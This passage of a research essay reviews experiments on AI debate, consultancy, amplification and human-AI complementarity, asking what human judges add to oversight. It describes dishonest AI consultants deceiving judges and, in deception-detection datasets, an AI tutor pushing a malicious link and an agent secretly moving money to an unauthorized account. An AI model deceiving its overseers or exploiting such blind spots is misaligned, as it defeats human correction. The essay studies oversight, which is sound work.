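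This works only if the debaters can write down the intermediate states. If a state is too long for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and adjust the description to suit whichever half is being challenged. An earlier copy of that debater can't do this, because when the honest debater asks it for one bit of the state at a particular step, it has to answer without knowing where the debate went next. The honest debater can then treat the copies' usual answers as a fixed account of the whole computation and look for the step where it goes wrong.

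The argument relies on the debaters being copies of each other. The honest debater must predict how the opponent's earlier copies will answer, and it can because both debaters have the same knowledge. Cross-examination therefore depends on the same similarity that causes shared blind spots, and does not correct them.

Cross-examination also fails when a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Elizabeth Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she used a standard principle of fluid mechanics to support the wrong answer. When she switched to the honest side, she was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't say where, so she had no useful question to ask.

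The questioner in this mechanism doesn't have to be a debater. The librarian could ask a copy from the start of the debate how an evening visitor would get home. The copy would have to answer before it knew whether the bus helped or hurt its case. This would combine her knowledge with a protection against evasion that the judges in the early physics debates didn't have. It is only practical with AI debaters, though. Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues approximated the rule. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the researchers returned to the earlier point, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there.

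### Questioning people who have read the story

Parrish and colleagues published two discouraging results about human judges in 2022. One paper is titled *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, and the other reports the same result for debates with two turns.

Michael and colleagues ran longer exchanges in which the judge could take part. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters stood in for future AI systems that would argue better than the models of 2023. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

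The judge began by stating how likely she thought each answer was. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns, with up to 750 characters each. Debaters could include up to 250 characters of quotation per turn, and the software marked quotations as genuine. The judge could ask questions, explain how she understood the argument or tell a debater what he still had to prove. She also updated her probabilities, which both debaters could see, so each knew when she was becoming less convinced of his answer. She could end the debate after any round.

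Her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she had chosen to continue. Before any deduction for length, a judge who stayed at 50 percent scored −1. A judge who was 90 percent sure of the correct answer scored −0.15, and one who was 90 percent sure of the wrong answer scored −3.32. If a judge was already 90 percent sure of the correct answer, another round improved her score only if it took her above about 93 percent.

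In consultancy, the judge questioned a single person who had read the story. This consultant defended either the correct answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge could read as much in each round as in a debate. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, in place of the human debaters and consultants, for a total of 413 sessions.

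| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When the experts were human, judges were right more often in debates than in consultancies, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy several months into the experiment and the set of participants changed over time.

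Judges could ask questions in both formats, so the ten-point difference measures the benefit of an informed opponent, not of questions. If anything, it shows that a judge's questions are a poor substitute for an opponent. Judges in consultancies asked for more rounds and saw more quotations, yet dishonest human consultants still fooled them 40 percent of the time. On average, judges in human consultancies scored worse than they would have by reporting 50 percent at the start and ending the session there.

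Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of wrong verdicts in the sessions with human experts. There were about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and one verdict could have several causes. These were the most common:

| Cause | Consultancy errors | Debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
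| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| Question was faulty | 4% | 13% |

About 13 of the 25 consultancy errors happened partly because the judge couldn't extract key evidence. To see a passage the consultant was hiding, she had to guess that it existed and ask about it, and the consultant could reply with a different quotation. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the decisive passage, but the researchers expect this to become harder when the answer lies in a larger body of evidence or the expert is better at hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the passage himself.

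Judges also ended debates too early. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 percent, she changed her mind and stopped immediately, so neither debater could respond to her new reasoning. Requiring one more round in these cases would be an easy fix. Honest debaters also left out evidence, which contributed to 46 percent of debate errors and would be harder to make up for. A judge who had read the story could have asked for the missing passage.

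Judges' questions seem to have worked better against GPT-4 than against human consultants, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch the model in a clumsy lie or get it to produce good arguments for the other side. An honest consultant never gave judges such a clear signal, so they always had some doubt. Their success at catching GPT-4 is weak evidence of how they would do against models that argue as well as the human consultants did.

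### Are a person's questions better than a model's?

Measuring what judges' questions add requires some judges who can ask them and some who can't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) included both. It used the same kind of question about the same kind of story, but GPT-4-Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, played all the debaters and consultants. For each turn the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the software kept the one most likely to persuade a judge. Twenty-one human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions under four conditions.

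| | Who asked questions | Who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | Human |
| Interactive debate | The judge | Human |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | Human |
| Interactive consultancy | The judge | Human |

Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. Judges in interactive debates, who could ask questions, were as accurate as judges in static debates, who read a fixed transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected questions to direct the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about.

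Their error analysis suggests an explanation. In 67 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Asking for better evidence doesn't help much if the debater can't find it. Unanswered questions from the judge contributed to only 5 percent of the errors. Judges also had just two chances to speak in a three-round debate, and 44 percent of those who filled in a feedback form said that more rounds would be useful.

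Combining several judges' verdicts helped much more than letting a judge ask questions. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judges' verdicts on the same question, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. They couldn't tell whether this was because the judges corrected each other's mistakes or because a weak performance by one honest debater mattered less. Either way, a developer with a few hours of human time might do better to spread it across several judges than to let one judge ask questions.

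Comparing the two forms of consultancy comes close to directly testing human questions against a model's. In one, the judge read a conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant, and in the other, she asked the questions herself. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. Across both forms, failure to draw out key evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to 74 percent of the wrong verdicts.

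The p-values faintly suggest that people asked slightly better questions than GPT-4-Turbo. Debate beat consultancy clearly when GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant (p = 0.001), but only narrowly when the human judge had (p = 0.048). Since both forms of debate were equally accurate, human questions may have improved consultancy a little. But with roughly 240 verdicts per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of five points between the two forms of consultancy.

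The comparison also changes both who writes the questions and whether the judge can follow up her own doubts, since some judges ask their own questions and others read GPT-4-Turbo's. If the judges who asked their own questions had done better, it would be hard to say whether people write better questions or judges benefit from asking their own. A cleaner test would have some judges read transcripts of other people's questions.

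Questions did not help when the judge was also a model. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters on 400 items and gave the transcripts to several model judges, whose accuracy fell slightly. In consultancy, however, model judges became more accurate with more rounds. The researchers think further questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. If so, questioning is useful mainly for raising doubts when there is no opponent to raise them.

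### Judges who know something about the subject

All these reading experiments have the same limitation. The stories were fictional and the judges hadn't read them, so the judges couldn't know anything relevant that the debaters didn't. Their questions could bring out what a debater knew, but couldn't supply a missing fact. The judges also lacked the background knowledge that would have led them to ask some useful questions.

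The researchers did this deliberately to test whether a judge can supervise an expert who knows more than she does, so their results are a poor guide to what a person could add from her own knowledge. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, static and interactive debate were equally accurate, which shows that uninformed questions added little, but informed questions might still add a great deal.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical, to decide whether claims were true. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, debated each claim for three rounds, and judges could question either one. In the consultancy condition, judges questioned a single copy that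 defended a randomly chosen side. Each condition had 448 sessions, and judges gave a verdict before and after each one.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical judges, though the smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Accuracy rose by about seven points in debate for both groups, so they differed mainly in how they responded to a single adviser.

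The judges' first verdicts, which reflected the views they already held, were right a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Those views therefore helped only a little, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Even a broadly correct view can mislead a judge. For example, someone who believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

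In 90 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant defended it, so the judge had no help from the AI in correcting the error. The judge still ended with the right answer in 17 of them (18.9 percent). These judges may have remembered something, asked a question that exposed a weakness, or simply distrusted the consultant. Distrust or chance must account for some of these cases. In the 135 sessions where the judge and the consultant were both right at the start, 10.4 percent of judges switched to the wrong answer. The difference between the two rates is at most a rough indication of how often judges corrected themselves for a good reason.

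In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Judges kept the right answer in only 49.3 percent of these sessions, with mainstream judges keeping it 39.5 percent of the time and skeptical judges 60.9 percent. A person who knows something the model has wrong can thus give up that knowledge under questioning or counterargument, even when she controls the questions. Adding an opposing debater reduced switches from right to wrong answers among mainstream judges, from 22.9 percent of all consultancy sessions to 8.6 percent of all debate sessions.

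Confident judges were harder to correct. In debates, judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 61.5 percent of the time when their confidence was low and 33.3 percent of the time when it was high. In the 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, unsure judges also gained more.

Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. After debates, GPT-4o judged 69.8 percent of the claims correctly and the humans 70.1 percent, but they agreed on only 67.9 percent. If these three figures describe the same sessions, only the humans were right on about 16 percent of the claims, and only the model was right on another 16 percent. If their errors had been independent, each share would have been about 21 percent. As with Shi and colleagues' items, human and model judges shared many of their errors, but far from all.

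Human judges weren't always the most accurate, however. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 beliefs of individual participants, its accuracy was 78.5 percent if the debaters were also told about them and 77.3 percent if they weren't. The researchers compared complete verdicts, so we can't tell from these figures whether a person's questions would have improved the debate for a model judge.

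Every judge in the human trial could ask questions, so the results don't separate the effect of questions from the effect of the debate itself. The debaters also had the scientific sources for each claim, so a judge would seldom have known a relevant fact that the debaters couldn't access. A test of the librarian's situation would give judges a relevant fact that neither debater has, and compare judges who could raise it during the debate with judges who could use it only in their verdict.

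## What can a human add by answering part of the problem?

A person can also answer part of the question herself, as one subagent among several. If someone asks the librarian when the last bus leaves, she can say "six" without having to follow a long argument or notice when a debater is being evasive. Whoever combines the answers can then check hers against the timetable.

A human participant can only answer the parts that reach her. In the original amplification proposal, a person divides the question and the model answers the parts. In recent experiments, the model instead divides the question, answers what it can, and sends people the parts it is unsure of. This saves a lot of human time, but if every copy of the model confidently makes the same mistake, that mistake may never reach a person.

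### One question, divided two ways

So far, the copies in the library example have failed to mention the bus. Suppose instead that they consider it, but all learned an old timetable in which buses run until ten.

If the librarian divides the question, she might ask how many people would come after six, what the evening staff would cost and how visitors would get home. A copy replies to the last question that they would take the bus, which runs until ten. She has to read this reply to write her own answer, and she knows that the bus now stops running at six. She may miss the mistake if she is tired or reads too quickly, but she at least has a chance to correct it.

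Now suppose the model divides the question. It answers each part, states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and sends the librarian every part below 0.8. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Part | Model's answer | Confidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people would come after six? | About 60 an evening | 0.85 | Model |
| How would they get home? | By bus, until ten | 0.95 | Model |
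| How many extra staff would the library need? | Two | 0.55 | Librarian |
| How crowded is the library on Saturdays? | Most seats taken | 0.60 | Librarian |

The librarian knows the staffing and the Saturday crowds well, so both of her answers improve on the model's. But nobody asked her about the bus, so when the model combines the four answers, it recommends evening hours.

If no copy thinks of transport, the table has no row for it. Transport would still be missing even if the developer raised the threshold until the librarian answered every part on the list. If she divides the question herself, she can add it, provided she thinks of it.

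### Mistakes on which the copies agree

The model in this example reports its confidence as a number. Developers can also ask it the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the measure of confidence, as Shi and colleagues did when they had a model divide questions. This seems more objective, but the answers will also match if the model makes the same mistake each time.

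Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no part of a problem five times, independently, and sends it to a person unless at least four answers agree. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, the model keeps a wrong answer about 19 percent of the time. At 95 percent, it keeps one about 98 percent of the time. So the person mostly receives the parts on which the attempts disagree, where another attempt might have caught the mistake anyway.

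### The program that played the human in 2018

Neither arrangement had a human participant in the first amplification experiments. A hand-written program divided the puzzles instead, but its work still usefully illustrates what a person would have to do.

In one puzzle, Christiano and colleagues gave the model a network of 64 points joined by one-way links and asked for the distance from point x to point y. The program first queried the model for the next stop on the way, then checked whether x linked to that stop. If not, it returned a question mark instead of an answer. If so, it queried the model for the distance from that stop to y and added one.

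The program also helped the model find better stops. It compared one of the model's suggestions with a second candidate, which was either another suggestion from the model or a random neighbor of x. If both were real neighbors, the program kept the closer one.

So the stand-in checked answers against the facts and proposed options the model hadn't, which is much of what one would want from the librarian. But it did both by rule, with no risk of forgetting. It also had no information beyond the puzzle, so the experiments had no equivalent of a participant who happens to know the bus timetable.

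### What distillation keeps of the person

Even when a real person divides the questions, she works through only a sample of them. A model called H' learns to imitate her and produces the training data for the main model, X, in her place.

In the puzzles, learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while learning how to divide a problem into parts took tens of thousands. A person who spent a minute on each of the 24,000 requests for the most demanding puzzle would still need 400 hours, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more requests.

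If the librarian asks about transport often enough, H' may learn to generate questions about it too, including for towns she has never visited. But X can learn the time of the last bus only from an answer in the training data. If the bus company later moves the last departure to eight, X will continue to output "six" until someone trains it on a new example. A user can mention the change in her question, but then she is supplying the missing knowledge herself.

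Christiano and colleagues plan to keep collecting human decisions throughout training, because X's answers change as it improves and H' has to learn how the person would respond to the new ones. Once the collection stops, though, she can't contribute anything new. The trained X also answers in a single step and may solve the problem quite differently from the way she divided it, so nobody can look over a list of parts and notice that transport is missing.

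According to Christiano and colleagues, if all goes well, the result approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. This improves capability but reduces independence. At the start, the librarian's errors differ from those of the model's copies. By the end, the model has learned to work as she does, so she and the copies all miss whatever she habitually forgets. Collecting decisions from several people should help, but a model trained to predict the most likely next question could easily drop one that only a single participant asked.

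*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a variant in which the amplified team also inspects the model at intervals during training. These inspections would be a natural time to bring in someone new. But a model may play the person's part in that team, and then the inspection adds no human perspective beyond what was already in the training data.

### People who see only one part

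Amplification also assumes that people can do useful work on a small piece of a problem. Ought (2018), a research organization, began testing this with groups of people and no machine learning. It aimed to divide hard questions into small pieces that people could supervise without knowing the big picture. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organizations divided questions among themselves, mostly reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Ought called these sessions exploratory and didn't present them as evidence for or against the idea. Ought then switched from having people divide a task to having them divide the evaluation of an expert's work (*What we do and why*, 2019).

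Ought (2020) reported an experiment of this second type. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Each participant saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people rated each step. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

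Participants who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favorable settings for combining ratings, the method passed 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and two other settings it tried gave 59 and 55 percent. People disagreed widely about the same steps.

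The mistakes show what people lose when they can't see the whole. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but this was clear only from remarks scattered through the review. Ought expresses the problem in probabilities. For a claim S, a quotation q and the whole text t,

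P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

In other words, the quotation makes the claim look probable, and the rest of the text all but rules it out.

Nine false claims passed under a fixed setting that Ought used to study the errors. In eight of them, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review and no sentence in it stated the flaw.

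This is a serious problem for a human subagent, who is useful partly because she can notice what everyone else has left out. If the librarian sees only the question "How many extra staff would the library need?", she can answer it perfectly without knowing that nobody had mentioned the bus.

A defender of amplification could reply that it gives people more freedom than Ought's judges had. The judges received one fixed step and couldn't ask about anything else, whereas a person in amplification chooses each subquestion after reading the previous answers. If a quotation looks odd, she can ask what the rest of the review says.

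A fair test of that reply would let people choose their own follow-up questions, and they may recover much of the lost context that way. But the reply applies only to the person who divides the question, not to someone who receives a single part.

Ought planned to use larger arguments and more varied evidence. Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The commenter Wei Dai later wrote there that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no further updates. He asked what this implied for schemes of this kind, and nobody replied under the post.

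### Sending people the uncertain parts

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse arrangement with a real model in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources but divided the work only on 191 questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. The results come from 122 of these.

GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered them and reported its confidence in each answer. Participants recruited online had to answer every part where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and could also correct the others. About one part in five went to people. GPT-5-mini then assembled the final answer. According to the paper's description of the interface, participants saw the model's proposed answers, but according to another passage they didn't.

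The table gives the number of correct answers. The last column also includes questions from pilot rounds.

| Dataset | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Divided work | Parts sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
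| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Big-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

Accuracy was higher than when people worked alone, by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. Xu and colleagues conclude that dividing the work helps when a question consists of problems that someone can solve independently.

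FACTS Search fits this explanation best. A typical question combines several facts, such as who won the election held in the year a certain politician was born. People answered almost half of the parts and could search the web for each one. They could also use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of the "human" answers may have come from another model.

People contributed almost nothing to the gain on QuALITY. They received about one part across 30 questions, and dividing the work produced exactly the same score as the model working alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain is only two of eleven questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles. This is still encouraging, because neither people nor the model had answered any of the eleven correctly alone.

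The paper's introduction reports a change of zero points on the deception task, but its detailed results show a large drop. Participants had to say whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. People alone were right on 9 of the 17 transcripts and the model alone on 14, but when the work was divided, all 17 answers were wrong.

Xu and colleagues traced this to the way GPT-5-mini divided the transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten parts about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor's behavior. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model produced 14 parts about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all with high confidence and sent none to a person.

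Getting 17 out of 17 wrong is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. About a third of the transcripts in the full datasets were harmless, so even a system that never suspected anything would probably have got a few right. Many of the final answers may not have been verdicts, because combining ten pieces of gardening advice, for example, tends to produce gardening advice. If so, the failure is weak evidence about people's ability to spot deception, because hardly anyone got the chance to try.

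Without the deception transcripts, dividing the work produced correct answers to 36 of 105 questions, compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the model alone. These differences are too small to show that dividing the work helped overall.

Both failures from the library example also occurred on the science questions and puzzles. On some GPQA questions, GPT-5-mini answered every part with a confidence of at least 0.9, sent nothing to people and still reached the wrong answer. On some logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into formal logic but left out the part that mattered, working out who could be telling the truth. The model did that step when it assembled the final answer, and no person checked it.

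### Does dividing a question only have to help a little?

One objection to amplification is that many problems don't divide well. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. They reply that a team of copies only has to beat a single copy, and that doing 10 percent better would be enough. They add that organizations of people often outperform individuals. The copies can also work one after another, so that later ones build on earlier answers.

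The GPQA results show that dividing the work can fail to meet even this modest requirement, since the divided effort got one question right while the model alone got four. They don't refute the original proposal, because the model divided the work and the participants were not scientists. People's score without help may also be slightly inflated, because the correct option was always listed first and participants chose the first option more often on GPQA than on other multiple-choice questions.

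The reply also concerns average performance, which can improve while a particular mistake remains. A team might estimate costs better in every round of training and still send evening visitors to a bus that no longer runs. The team could meet the requirement to beat a single copy without anyone finding that mistake.

### Parts that arrive already filled in

Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of judgment to make, so that the question about suspicious behavior doesn't disappear. They also suggest using fewer parts and always including the step that decides the answer.

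Shi and colleagues adopted some of these ideas in their later study. Their model, Gemini, stated the overall objective and explained why each part mattered. It filled in an answer where its repeated attempts agreed, and participants could edit these answers. Participants answered the remaining parts. The model then either divided the unresolved parts further or wrote a final answer for participants to review.

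On CulturalBench, the set of questions about countries' customs, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the parts in advance. In 86.5 percent of sessions, it left none unanswered, so participants mostly reviewed its answers and seldom supplied their own. Gemini had no web search when it prepared these parts, so its repeated attempts agreed based on memory alone. Someone who lives in a place may know its customs better than a model that has learned about them only from text.

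A developer could add an empty row to the list, where the participant can write a question that the model left out. The interfaces in both studies let people change answers, but their descriptions mention no way to add a part. An empty row would be easy to build, and the librarian could use it to add a question about the bus when every copy of the model has omitted it. But she would still have to think of the bus while looking at a list that seems complete.

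Filling in answers has an advantage over sending people only the uncertain parts, because people can also see the confident mistakes. The librarian would see "By bus, until ten" in a box that she could edit. But it would appear among several correct answers, and to correct it she would have to stop and doubt it.

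## Does a human's correction survive AI assistance?

The librarian can correct "By bus, until ten" when it appears in an editable box, but seeing that answer may make her less likely to remember that the last bus leaves at six. Most roles for people in debate and amplification carry this risk because they involve assistance, meaning that the person sees the model's evidence, reasoning or answers before judging. A judge reads the debaters' arguments before deciding, and the person who combines subanswers reads what the copies wrote.

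Even if the librarian keeps her own answer, the scheme may not use it. For each item, the developer needs a rule for choosing between her answer and the model's, which is called routing. A rule that picks the model's answer whenever the model's confidence is high will restore the ten o'clock bus to the final answer.

### Checking facts with an AI's notes

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested how the form of assistance affects people's judgment. The researchers, then at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers the company's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Participants recruited online could search the web while judging whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

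The team also trained a Gemini model to do the same job. The model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. For example, to check the claim that strawberries supply a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs, the model found one quotation giving 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries and another giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and rated the claim accurate. The model checked each sentence 50 times. The team took its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

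Working alone, the model was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences and individual participants were right on 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, less often than people were. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these sentences because a scheme that kept the model's answer wherever its confidence was high would send them to people.

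The experiment had ten groups of about 72 participants each. One group worked without assistance. Eight saw different parts of the model's output, ranging from its search results alone to everything it had produced. The last group saw two full outputs side by side, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Every assisted group was also warned that the information could be misleading.

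### What each display did to people's judgment

Over-reliance means accepting the model's wrong answer when the person would have done better alone. To detect it, the researchers split the sentences by whether the model had judged them correctly, then compared each assisted group with the unassisted one. "No clear change" in the table means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
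|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower |
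| Two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

Of the nine displays, search results with selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence, worked best. Evidence raised people's overall accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3 to 73.3 percent, the only significant improvement. It helped them when the model was right and did not harm them when it was wrong. In direct comparisons, though, evidence clearly beat only two other displays, the opposing outputs and the verdict with confidence.

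When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts, they did very well on the sentences that the model had got right. But their overall accuracy was 69.8 percent, which implies that they were right on only about 45 percent of the sentences the model had got wrong, down from 61.5 percent without help. This is a bad result for an oversight scheme, because people add nothing by repeating the model's correct answers and are needed to catch its mistakes.

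A verdict shown alone did not cause significant over-reliance, but that doesn't show it is safe. Among the displays that showed no clear harm, the largest estimated drop was almost as large as the drop for a verdict with confidence, which only just reached significance. The groups were small, so the results don't clearly separate harmful displays from harmless ones.

Evidence may help even when the model's verdict is wrong, because a model can find the right web page and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person who reads the quotation without the model's conclusion can still get the answer right. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences only by the final verdict, so they can't say how often this happened.

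Participants who saw two opposing outputs were right on 64.9 percent of the sentences, the lowest figure of any group, though not significantly below that of the unassisted group. A single output misled people when it was wrong and helped them when it was right, and adding the opposing output seems to have removed both effects. People may have ignored both outputs. The display contained twice as much text as the next longest one, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides.

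This is weak evidence against debate because neither side could reply to the other, and participants could look up the facts themselves. In the reading experiments described earlier, judges could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, so they had much more to gain from a debate.

In a further test, participants who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their answers right. The bonus seems to have made participants try harder, because it raised unassisted accuracy on the sentences that the model had got wrong from 61.4 to 67.1 percent.

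### When people get better at the task

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of participants, who had more practice at checking facts. Their unassisted accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 67.3 to 74.1 percent. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0 percent.

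In the earlier experiment, the same display made no clear difference overall, because the benefit on sentences the model got right offset the harm on those it got wrong. Practiced participants needed less help with the sentences the model got right, and they had more correct judgments to abandon on the others.

The librarian resembles the practiced participants, at least on questions about her town. An interface that helps newcomers could make her judgments worse, and a developer who tested it only on newcomers would miss this. Repeated testing could catch the problem, but it requires sentences or questions with a reliable answer key, which are harder to find for more difficult work.

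### Choosing from the model's candidates

Developers can also show people several possible answers instead of one, in the hope that an alternative will prompt people to question the model's top answer. Xu and colleagues tested this with "top-2 assistance", which showed participants the two answers GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation.

On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, individual participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

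Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving a reader one specific hypothesis to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, participants sometimes used a suggestion to avoid checking at all.

Shi and colleagues changed the design to discourage this. Their top-N assistance showed participants up to three of Claude Sonnet's candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence in each. They also tested subtask delegation, in which participants reviewed and completed a list of parts that Gemini had prepared. The table compares majority answers from three assisted participants with those from three unassisted ones.

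| | Top-N, compared with Sonnet | Subtask delegation, compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Where the model was right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Top-N reduced the opportunity (the share of items on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong) from 12.7 to about 7 percent. The accuracy of a perfect referee choosing between the human answer and Sonnet's would drop from 78 to about 72 percent. A developer who looked only at the first row of the table might conclude that subtask delegation was a modest success.

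Hiding the model's ranking didn't stop people from choosing its top-ranked answer. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another listed answer was right. Of the participants who picked a listed answer, only 11 percent chose the correct one on questions about deceptive messages, and 16 percent on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Random picks from two or three listed answers would have been correct more often. Sonnet's explanation of the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or people may already have been inclined towards the same mistake.

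With assistance, people also lost some of the caution that had set them apart from Sonnet on the household-robot tasks. Unassisted participants correctly judged 89.7 percent of the detailed, dangerous instructions. Accuracy on these fell to 81.2 percent with top-N and 84.9 percent with subtask delegation, while accuracy on harmless instructions improved.

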